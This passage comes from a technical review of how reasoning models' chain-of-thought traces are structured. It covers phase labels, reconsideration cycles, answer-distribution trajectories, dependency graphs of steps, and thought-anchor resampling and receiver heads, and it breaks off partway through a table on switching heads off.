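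*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) reports a similar pattern with different labels and a different labelling model. The labels come from an educational scheme with six levels of thinking: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Llama-3.3-70B divided the traces of seven reasoning models into steps and labelled them. On three sets of mathematics problems, most models began by remembering and understanding. In the middle of the traces, applying a procedure made up 40% to 60% of steps. In two Qwen3 models, evaluating rose from almost no steps at the start to about half of the steps at the end. These figures are shares of the steps in each part of the trace, so the heights of the curves are comparable, but they are still averages.

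Phi-4-Reasoning did not follow this progression. Steps labeled as remembering rose to about 55% of its total at the end, because it often kept restating its intended answer and the required format. Under ThinkARM's labels, its share of each type of step looks much like that of the other models. Whether a model counts as unusual therefore depends partly on the labels, though the two studies also used different problems. The study using Bloom's scheme supports the large-scale progression, but it cannot test for loops that begin with exploration because the scheme has no label for tentative suggestions.

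### Loops within a trace

To find loops, Li and colleagues reduced each trace to its sequence of labels and searched for short patterns that distinguish reasoning traces from other text. They ranked the patterns by mutual information, which is zero if a pattern is equally common in both kinds of text and higher the better its presence predicts which kind a text is. Explore followed by Monitor ranked first when reasoning traces were compared with the models' final answers and when they were compared with text from standard models. Monitor followed by Explore, Verify followed by Explore, and Explore followed by Verify also ranked in the top ten in both comparisons.

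A loop of this kind might read "Maybe I can use symmetry. Wait. Perhaps induction would be simpler." Because these patterns occur within single traces, averaging cannot have created them. But the analysis records only whether a pattern occurs at least once. R1's traces are 13 times as long as Qwen2.5-32B's responses and have over 100 times as many Explore tokens, so they have far more chances to contain one. The loops clearly occur in reasoning traces and seldom elsewhere, but they may be no more frequent than the amount of exploration alone would produce. Comparing each trace with a shuffled version of its labels would help settle this.

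In *NEX*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same phases in a model's neurons, the units of the small networks that process each token. They divided each trace into blocks of 32 tokens and counted the neurons that first became active in each block. They took many new neurons as a sign of exploring and reuse of earlier ones as a sign of consolidating. A statistical model then sorted the blocks into two states, favoring the same state from one block to the next. Two people judged 2,858 of the resulting stretches by their wording. The model's labels matched their judgments for 98% of the exploring stretches and 81% of the consolidating ones.

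This method needs no language model to label the text, and it works on one trace at a time. But with only two states, a trace that leaves one must enter the other, so the alternation is partly a result of the method. The number of phases is more informative. Chen and colleagues compared 19 variants of Qwen3-4B, made by blending a version that answers directly with one that reasons at length. Accuracy peaked in variants with about 12 exploring phases per trace.

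### What follows exploration in correct and incorrect solutions

If too much exploration can hurt, what a model does after exploring may matter more than how much it explores. Li and colleagues used logistic regression on 500 traces from five reasoning models to predict whether each answer was correct. The predictors were the length of the trace, the share of each label and the number of transitions from each label to each other label. A penalty in the regression removed predictors that added little.

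The table shows the results for exploration. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Explore, then Monitor | +0.41 | × 1.51 |
| Explore, then Analyze | +0.31 | × 1.36 |
| Explore, then Answer | −0.41 | × 0.66 |
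| Explore, then Verify | −0.45 | × 0.64 |
| Share of tokens under Explore | −0.54 | × 0.58 |

After a tentative idea, the model more often paused or did further analysis in correct solutions, and more often went straight to an answer or a check in incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that these checks come too early, before the idea is definite enough to test. They also write that in incorrect solutions the model tends to carry on calculating after exploration, but the regression gave no weight to that transition.

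The contrast between pausing and checking is uncertain because GPT-5 mislabeled about one in eight Monitor sentences as Verify, and the two labels have opposite signs in the regression. Difficulty could also explain part of the result, because hard problems probably lead to both more exploration and more errors, and the regression doesn't include a measure of difficulty.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues ran a similar regression on 9,132 traces, half of them correct. Moving from applying a procedure to evaluating it was associated with correct answers, while going back and forth between analysing and evaluating was associated with errors, so loops are not a good sign in themselves. Adding a trace's structure to its length improved predictions only modestly. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, a model that used length alone would rank the correct one higher 61% of the time, compared with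 68% when the labels and transitions were added and 50% for guessing.

### A first solution and repeated reconsideration

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the back-and-forth in much larger units than sentences. The researchers read R1's traces to identify its stages, then had GPT-4o label 400 traces from four tasks and inspected the results. R1 first defines the problem. In the "bloom cycle", it then breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first answer. In the "reconstruction cycles" that follow, it reconsiders its solution, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Finally, it decides on an answer.

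The first cycle is usually the longest. Later cycles tend to get shorter, with an occasional longer one. In long cycles, the model typically tries a new approach and follows it to an answer. In short ones, it either drops a new idea partway or returns to something it has already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

One example asks how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then tries fixing one person's seat and gets 240. It returns to this approach in several later cycles, and another variation in cycle 20 gives 480. Trying a new approach is exploration, and working it out is consolidation. The repeated returns fit neither description well, because they don't open a new possibility or settle an old one. R1 repeated more of its own wording on harder problems, so a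 long run of "wait" and "alternatively" may contain little exploration.

Marjanović and colleagues identified the cycles by reading individual traces, so averaging did not create them. But the cycles may partly be a style that R1 learned from its training examples, which its developers filtered and partly corrected. On MATH-500, Qwen3-235B went through the same stages as R1, but gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without the cycles of reconsideration, so a model can evidently reason well in writing without them.

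### Exploration in the model's answer probabilities

A sentence's label describes its wording, which may not show whether the model could still reach different answers. A model could write "alternatively" when nearly every continuation would end in the same answer, or use no tentative words when its continuations would split evenly between two answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured exploration from the answers that a model's continuations would reach.

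They stopped a trace every 16 tokens and had the model continue from each stopping point 16 times. The share of continuations that end in each answer estimates the model's answer distribution at that point, and the distributions along the trace form a trajectory. Each continuation includes further reasoning, so the distribution shows where the trace is likely to lead, not necessarily an answer the model has already worked out.

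The researchers describe each trajectory by four properties:

- Exploration is the effective support, roughly the number of answers still in contention. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, the effective support is exp(−Σ p(a) ln p(a)). It equals 1 when one answer is certain and 2 when two answers are equally likely.
- Revision is the number of times the leading answer changes, along with the number of times an earlier leader returns.
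- Motion is how far the probabilities move. For each pair of neighbouring points, it is half the sum of the absolute changes.
- Commitment time is the point from which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 until the end, as a fraction of the length of the trace. If no answer does so, it is undefined.

The seating problem can serve as an illustration, with invented probabilities at five evenly spaced points.

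| Point | 720 | 240 | 480 | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

At point 0, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.04, so the support is exp(1.04) = 2.83. The average support over the five points is 1.67. The lead changes twice, from 720 to 240 and back, and the second change is a return. The motion is 0.40 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.10 = 1.80, but the first and last distributions differ by only 0.50, so most of the movement cancels out. 720 reaches 0.90 at point 1 but then loses the lead, so the model commits only at point 3, and the commitment time is 3/4 = 0.75.

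Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues call a trace like this a detour success, because the correct answer leads at the start and the end but not throughout. In a rescue, the correct answer starts behind but leads by the end. In an escape, the correct answer leads at first, but the model then reasons its way to a wrong one. Detour successes and rescues both end with the correct answer, so they can't be distinguished by the final answer alone. Effective support doesn't indicate whether the leading answer is correct unless it is combined with other information.

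The study covered sixteen models and four question sets. The most accurate quarter of the model and question-set pairs had narrower support, fewer changes of leader, less motion and earlier commitment than average. This agrees with ThinkARM's finding that a large share of exploration is associated with wrong answers. Strong models may simply need to explore less because they are often right from the start.

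Differences between traces by the same model on the same set of questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in effective support. This includes differences between the questions, because each trace answered a different one, but it still means a model's average profile is a poor guide to any one of its traces.

Some of the variation must be noise, because 16 continuations give only a rough estimate. Suppose the true probability of an answer stays at 0.9. At each point, there is about a 7% chance that fewer than 13 of the 16 continuations will give that answer, which puts the estimate below 0.8. Over ten points, the chance of at least one such drop is about 50%. A model that committed early can therefore appear to commit late, and when two answers have similar probabilities, the more likely one can appear to change even though the probabilities have stayed the same.

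The method has also rarely been used on the kind of trace this view is about. Only one of the sixteen models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, was a reasoning model, and the researchers limited responses to 600 tokens. R1's responses in the ThinkARM study were about 15 times as long. Measuring a trace of that length every 16 tokens would take more than 9,000 continuations.

### Easier problems and other subjects

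Most of this evidence comes from difficult mathematics, and models divide their tokens differently on other material. Li and colleagues found that on 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode used 56% of its tokens for verifying and less than 4% for exploring, while R1 used 7% for exploring. When the first method works, there may be little to explore, and a model can fill a long trace with checks.

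Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also had models judge whether arguments were logically valid and choose the correct order of adjectives. On these tasks, the models spent less of their traces applying procedures and more on understanding than they did in mathematics. They also evaluated more in the middle of the trace, since both tasks require a judgement. Evaluation still rose towards the end, so late checking is the most widely shared feature of how traces develop overall.

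Marjanović and colleagues also found R1's cycles of reconsideration outside mathematics, when it read grammatically confusing sentences, dealt with misleading context and answered harmful questions. R1 used about the same amount of text to define the problem in every task, and the tasks differed mainly in how long it spent reconsidering.

In programming, the pattern varies between models. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) found that Qwen3 models of different sizes worked in repeated cycles, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model usually moved through the stages in order and often skipped writing the code. The study suggests that the models learned these styles from the different traces used to train them.

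## The case that a trace is a graph with many unused branches

A sequence of phases or cycles shows the order of the steps but not which earlier steps each one uses. A model may calculate a value, spend fifty sentences on something else and then use it. It may also abandon a line of work, so that nothing it wrote there contributes to the answer.

A third view therefore treats a trace as a graph. The steps are nodes, and an edge runs from each step to every later step that depends on it. Edges only run forward through the text, so the graph has no loops and is called a directed acyclic graph. On this view, some steps have a path to the answer and the rest form unused branches.

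### Nodes and edges in ReasoningFlow

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed scheme for drawing such graphs. A node is usually one sentence, but annotators split a sentence if its parts do different jobs. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", for example, the first part gives a result and the second plans a check. The question is labelled Context, and eight other labels cover the model's text. The examples below come from the annotation guide.

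| Node label | What the node does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Announces what comes next | "Let me calculate the numerator:" |
| Fact | Gives outside knowledge | "2^10 is 1024." |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier nodes | "So, there are no real solutions to the inequality." |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier node | "The temperature is 25°C" |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false | "If it were 4," |
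| Example | Gives an instance of a general idea | "Take n=1:" |
| Reflection | Expresses an opinion or feeling about earlier nodes | "This is confusing." |
| Conclusion | States an answer to the question | "Final answer is 5." |

There are 14 edge labels in four groups.

| Group | Edge labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | A premise leads to a result (infer) |
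| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | A result prompts a plan to check it (verify) |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | A calculation is followed by "Wait, no." (negative) |
| Validate | support, attack | A later node contradicts an earlier one (attack) |

Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) set the main rule for drawing edges in the first version of the scheme. A reader who sees only a step and the earlier steps linked to it must be able to understand the step and judge whether it is right. The 2026 version adds that no link should be superfluous. An edge therefore marks an earlier step that a reader needs, which may not be one the model used.

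### An annotated trace

Suppose the question is "Find a prime p for which p + 9 is also prime", and a model writes the eight steps below. The last column lists the edges that lead into each step, where Q stands for the question.

| Step | Text | Label | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I will try odd and even values of p in turn. | Planning | Q (proceed) |
| 2 | Suppose p is odd. | Assumption | 1 (decompose) |
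| 3 | Then p + 9 is even and greater than 2. | Reasoning | Q, 2 (infer) |
| 4 | So p + 9 is not prime, and p cannot be odd. | Reasoning | Q, 3 (infer), 2 (attack) |
| 5 | Now suppose p is even. | Assumption | 1 (decompose), 2 (proceed) |
| 6 | The only even prime is 2. | Fact | none |
| 7 | Then p = 2 and p + 9 = 11, which is prime. | Reasoning | Q, 5, 6 (infer) |
| 8 | The answer is 2. | Conclusion | 7 (infer) |

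The attack edge marks the contradiction, and the edge from step 2 to step 5 marks the move to the other case. The odd case is an unused branch because no step on the way to the answer uses "p is odd" as a premise. Steps 3 and 4 have no path to step 8, and step 2 has one only through the change of case.

If the question had asked for every such prime, the answer would depend on ruling out the odd case, and step 4 would need an edge to step 8. The model could have written the same eight steps for either question, so whether a branch is unused depends partly on how the annotator reads the task.

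### What a tree leaves out

Earlier schemes used trees, in which each node has a single parent. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LCoT2Tree, a tool that turns a trace into a tree. A language model first summarises the trace as a numbered outline. The tool then cuts the trace into "thoughts" at cue words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The language model matches each thought to points in the outline and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. If a thought goes deeper into the outline, the tool attaches it to the previous thought. Otherwise, the tool goes back and starts a new branch.

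The shape of these trees helps predict whether an answer is correct. In balanced sets of right and wrong answers from five reasoning models, a classifier given the trees was right about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for one given only the length of the trace. Wrong answers often had too much or too little branching. Jiang and colleagues also found that some wrong answers had well-formed trees, because a tree contains no check on the calculations.

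*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the structure of a solution from the order in which the model worked on it. The nodes of its tree are partial solutions, each attached to the one it builds on. A second layer records the model's jumps between nodes and labels them as calculating, verifying or backtracking, so a return to an old idea doesn't add a new node. People who checked the automatically generated trees and jumps for MATH-500 problems judged about 80% to be correct.

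A tree can show where a model branched and turned back, but not how a step combines separate results. In the example, step 7 needs the question, the assumption in step 5 and the fact in step 6. If a tree attaches it to step 5, the other two links are lost. A tree also loses links when a model solves two halves of a problem in separate branches and then joins them. The annotation instructions in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) allow a step to join branches but describe this as rare, so a tree of whole branches may lose less than a tree of sentences.

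In the trees that linguists draw for written texts, edges also cannot cross. Lee and colleagues found that this restriction would remove about 43% of the edges in their data.

### How reliable the graphs are

To test the scheme, four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two people annotated each trace independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.885 for node labels and 0.919 for edges.

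These scores are high, but the annotators had helped design the scheme and all worked from the same set of nodes, which one of them had marked out in advance. They disagreed most often about whether a node was Reasoning or something else, and when they did, they usually disagreed about the edge labels too.

The main findings come from 1,260 traces that Google's Gemini models annotated automatically. Five models wrote the traces in response to 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 24 debating topics. The best annotator had an F1 score of 0.865 for node labels and 0.646 for edges when compared with the hand-made graphs. For edges, F1 combines the share of predicted edges that are right with the share of true edges found. If the two shares were equal, about 35% of the automatic edges would be wrong and about 35% of the hand-made edges would be missing.

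The edge score rose to 0.869 when a person corrected the automatic output for 30 traces instead of drawing the graphs from scratch. But someone correcting a finished graph may accept an edge that they would not have drawn. After repeated technical failures, the team had to use a smaller model for all the labels on 289 traces, and that model scored 0.583 on edges.

### Sparse graphs with similar local patterns

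Longer traces did not have more edges per node. QwQ-32B averaged 456 nodes on AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 29 on debating topics. In every combination of model and task, nodes had an average of between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges. The example above has 13 edges for eight nodes, or about 1.6 per node. The rule against superfluous edges helps to keep this number low.

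To compare models, Lee and colleagues counted triplets of two nodes and the edge between them, such as a Reasoning node joined to a Planning node by a verify edge. They then measured the difference between two models' triplet distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence that is zero when the distributions are identical.

The divergence between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B was 0.083, but it was only 0.010 between DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the reasoning models built on them. Training to reason therefore seems to have made the two models' traces more alike. The traces also grouped more clearly by task than by model.

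However, triplets capture only local patterns, so a trace with one long abandoned branch could contain the same triplets as a trace with ten short ones. Studies of larger structures have found clear differences between reasoning models. On arithmetic puzzles and MATH-500, Zeng and colleagues found that R1 tried more candidate solutions and made longer jumps than Grok 3 Mini Beta, although the two were about equally accurate. A classifier given only LCoT2Tree's trees could distinguish a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs from Grok 93% of the time, but from R1 only 68% of the time, which is another sign that models pick up habits by imitation.

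### Assumptions and errors that lead nowhere

A graph helps separate mistakes from deliberate suppositions. In the example, "p is odd" is false of the answer but isn't an error. Only 2.8% of ReasoningFlow's nodes are assumptions. ReasoningFlow reports 161 patterns of proof by contradiction, in which a later step refutes the assumption, and 2,514 patterns of case-by-case search, in which one assumption leads to the next. Together these cover 42% of the assumptions.

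To find real errors, the researchers had a language model judge each reasoning step in the AIME and GPQA traces, with the nodes up to two edges back as context. They then checked whether each faulty step had a path to an answer. Across the three reasoning models, 79.6% of errors had no such path, 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures are averages over models and question sets, so they hide some variation.

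| Model | Errors on AIME | Unused | Errors on GPQA | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 3,398 | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 2,928 | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 63.9% | 1,409 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | 83 | 33.7% | 438 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 200 | 90.0% | 405 | 28.9% |

Most errors by the reasoning models were unused on both sets, but this pattern is not exclusive to them, since DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of unused errors on AIME.

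The researchers checked 153 of the errors the judge flagged and found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were partly errors and 20% were not errors. They also inspected 30 of the unused errors. In 40% of these, the model had switched to another strategy, in 33% it had corrected itself, and in 10% it had rejected the assumption behind the step. In another 10%, the annotator had missed an edge.

When GPT-5.1 drew the graphs for R1's AIME traces, the share of errors that went unused hardly changed, at 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how many lead to a wrong answer.

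Only 8.3% of the flagged errors in R1's 198 GPQA traces led to wrong answers, but the traces averaged nearly 15 errors each, so that share still amounts to 243 errors. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied traces from Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks, where a program can check each step against everything the model has established so far. After controlling for task and trace length, the odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high when a trace contained a result that its earlier steps did not permit. The model's own checks rarely caught such results.

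### Whether the model relies on the same links

High agreement between annotators shows that people read a trace the same way, but the model may not have used the links they drew. It could write "therefore" after two premises while predicting the result from the question. Lee and colleagues compared their edges with dependencies measured by attention suppression and found a poor match.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested a similar kind of graph by removing text. For each step, they compared the model's predictions given all the earlier steps, only the linked ones, and none. If D₁ is the KL divergence between the first two predictions and D₂ is the divergence between the last two, the links miss a share D₁ / (D₁ + D₂) of the dependence. For example, if D₁ is 1 nat and D₂ is 4 nats, the links miss 20%.

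For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the share was 18% to 26% over whole responses, depending on the question set, but only 3% to 5% for the final answer alone. The links therefore account for most of the measured dependence, and for nearly all of it at the answer. Some of the rest may come from the deletion itself, which leaves the model with off-policy text. The responses also averaged only about 400 to 900 tokens, and a long trace has many more unlinked steps that the model could draw on.

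Liu and colleagues also deleted every step without a path to the answer and had the model answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and question set, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, as would be expected if those steps were unused. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) aims to make reasoning more efficient by using a dependency graph in training to credit steps for their part in reaching the answer.

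But a branch can influence a trace without supplying a premise for the answer. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw a graph of each trace and mark the abandoned steps. In all ten reasoning models they studied, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong, even among traces for the same question.

To look for a causal effect, they cut off incorrect traces from R1 and gpt-oss-120b just after an abandoned branch. They then had the models continue from the text with the branch intact, removed, or replaced by a short summary.

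| Model and branch | With the branch | Without it | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing a branch raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer by 8 to 14 percentage points. All of these traces had originally ended in a wrong answer, so restarting from an earlier point might have helped anyway. There is some evidence that the content of a branch matters too, because adding a summary for gpt-oss-120b's first branch removed most of the gain even though the model restarted from the same point.

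The two deletion experiments are compatible because the deletions happened at different stages of reasoning. Liu and colleagues deleted unused steps after the model had finished reasoning and only had to write the answer, whereas Feng and colleagues deleted a branch while the model still had to choose its next steps. A graph of premises does not represent how an abandoned attempt changes what the model tries next.

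## The case that a few sentences steer the rest

A fourth view is that a step's importance depends on how it changes the rest of the trace, whether or not it supplies a premise for the answer. On this view, most steps follow almost automatically from earlier ones, and a small number determine where the trace goes. Bogdan and colleagues call these few steps thought anchors. They searched for them by resampling, finding attention heads that concentrate on a few sentences, and suppressing attention.

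### Single tokens that change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier, token-level version of this idea: text contains "forking tokens", where exchanging one probable token for another greatly changes what follows. They tested this on GPT-3.5, which is not a reasoning model. The model first answered each question by always choosing its most probable token. At every position in that answer, the researchers then sampled 30 continuations from each token with a probability of at least 5%. They weighted the resulting answers by the token's probability to get a distribution of answers for each position.

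One question depended on naming an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". After that, almost every continuation ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Less obvious tokens also changed the likely answer. In a word problem about electricity, the most likely answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket after the words "weekly consumption".

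A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 43% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and in 27% of those from GSM8K, but none in a simple coin-flip task. Unlikely forks can still matter, because a response passes many of them. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of diverting the text, there is only a 37% chance that none of them will. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the average chance of finishing without a major shift at between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

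### Twenty traces and a problem about bits

Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences in reasoning traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They stopped analyzing a trace once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, since no later sentence could make much difference.

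GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. The examples below come from one of the correct traces, except the last.

| Type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | "Okay, so I have this problem" |
| Plan generation | Decides what to do | "Let me compute each term:" |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or a detail | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
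| Active computation | Calculates | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers results | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self checking | Checks earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

Active computation made up 33% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20%, plan generation 16% and uncertainty management 14%.

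In the example trace, the model works out how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which gives 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The model reached this answer by a longer route. The trace's sentences are numbered from 0.

| Sentences | What the model writes |
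|---|---|
| 0–11 | Multiplies five digits by four and gets 20 bits |
| 12 | Wants to make sure, perhaps by converting the number or looking for a leading zero |
| 13 | Proposes finding the decimal value and then the number of bits it needs |
| 14–33 | Converts the number to 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Places it between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288) and gets 19 bits |
| 42–45 | Notices the conflict with 20 |
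| 46–63 | Repeats the conversion and gets 19 again |
| 64–73 | Considers leading zeros as the reason for the difference |

### Resampling with and without a sentence

To measure the importance of a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues compared two sets of 100 rollouts. One set starts just after S. The other starts just before it, so the model writes some replacement, T, and carries on from there. Often T means the same as S, in which case the comparison reveals little about S. The researchers therefore kept only the rollouts in which T has a different meaning:

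importance(S) = D_KL [ p(answer | T, where T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. Because 0.8 was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, the filter removes about half of the replacements.

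A hypothetical example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose 90% of rollouts that keep S reach the correct answer and the rest all reach the same wrong one. Half of the replacements mean the same as S and also succeed 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 30% of the time. Without the filter, the success rate after a replacement is 60% and the divergence is 0.31 nats. With the filter, only the replacements that differ in meaning remain, so the success rate is 30% and the divergence is 1.03 nats.

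The estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter, and replacements for calculations pass less often than replacements for plans or doubts. Because the vectors reflect a sentence's general content, two calculations that differ by one digit may count as the same, even though that digit could decide the answer. Macar and colleagues also point out that the idea in a removed sentence can reappear later in the trace.

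In the trace about bits, the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model converges on the wrong answer, 20. It rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 during resampling. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that began to write out the first digit as 0110, with the leading zero visible. The two that led to the correct answer were "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" and a proposal to convert the number step by step. The first means nearly the same as sentence 13, which suggests that the plan, not its exact wording, made the difference.

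Across all 20 traces, planning and uncertainty management had higher average importance than fact retrieval and calculation. Self-checking sentences scored low, and final answers scored lowest. Some of the difference between types may come from where they occur in a trace. Problem setup, which scores fairly high, occurs about a tenth of the way through on average, while final answers occur about nine tenths of the way through, when few continuations can still change course.

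The method also requires a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 rollouts. If these average half the length of the trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens.

### Why forced answers favour calculation

Earlier studies often measured a step's importance by cutting off the trace and forcing an answer. Bogdan and colleagues tried this too. After each sentence, they added a phrase that introduces the final answer and sampled 100 answers. They calculated the KL divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the sentence. By this measure, active computation was the most important type of sentence.

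The next table uses invented figures to show how the two measures can rank the same sentences in opposite ways.

| Point in the trace | Correct when forced to answer | Correct when allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 5% | 30% |
| After the plan | 5% | 85% |
| After the first calculation | 10% | 85% |
| After the last calculation | 95% | 90% |

A plan gives the model no result to report, so forced answers don't improve until the last calculation. But once the model has written the plan, it nearly always does the calculations, so its chance of eventual success jumps at the plan. For the same reason, forced answers don't reveal the role of sentence 13 in the trace about bits.

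A step can therefore score low under resampling even if the answer depends on it. The model may need a calculation and also be almost certain to write it each time. The result is compatible with the view that written steps carry the computation, because resampling measures which steps determine the model's approach and gives little information about which steps it needs to carry out that approach.

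### Effects on later sentences

Resampling can also measure how one sentence, S, affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues calculated the probability that the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when S is present, and subtracted the probability that it appears when a sentence with a different meaning replaces S. A positive result means that S makes the later sentence more likely.

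They applied this to an incorrect trace for a problem about how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's." by 0.39. Later, the model calculated the difference as 187 − 98 = 89, which raised the probability of six later doubts and checks by 0.16 to 0.28. The next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference.", raised the probability of five of them by 0.25 to 0.32.

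So a calculation can also steer a trace, even though calculations have little influence on average. The answer was still wrong after the checks because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. The correct difference is 90.

### Receiver heads

Resampling treats the model as a black box, so Bogdan and colleagues looked inside it for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences, which gave a sentence-by-sentence attention matrix. They then averaged each column to measure how much attention a sentence receives from later ones. They left out pairs fewer than four sentences apart, because nearby sentences attend to each other anyway.

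To measure how concentrated a head's attention is, the researchers calculated the kurtosis of these column averages. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so a few extreme values raise it greatly. If one sentence in 100 receives all the attention, the kurtosis is about 98. If ten sentences share it equally, the kurtosis is about 8, and if 50 do, it is 1. The researchers call heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

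The same heads tend to behave this way on different problems. Kurtosis values calculated for each head on two halves of the problem set correlated at 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation was already 0.45 among randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

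Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. Plans and doubts also ranked high under resampling, but self-checks ranked low. A check that confirms an earlier result may receive attention without changing the final answer.

In the trace about bits, receiver heads divide the text into stretches that begin at sentences 13, 20, 34, 42, 46 and 59. Several of these sentences start a new piece of work, such as sentence 20, which begins the calculation, and sentence 34, which introduces the formula for the number of bits. Resampling gives most of the weight to the single change of direction at sentence 13, while the receiver heads also mark the start of each later stage.

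#### Comparison with a base model

Training a model to reason may strengthen this concentration. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B, which had no such training. The highest-ranked sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. A similar comparison with R1-Distill-Llama-8B found no difference, and the researchers call the conclusion somewhat tenuous.

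#### Switching receiver heads off

The team also switched heads off and measured accuracy on 32 MATH problems, with 16 attempts at each. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in each layer. With no heads switched off, accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads switched off, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
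| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

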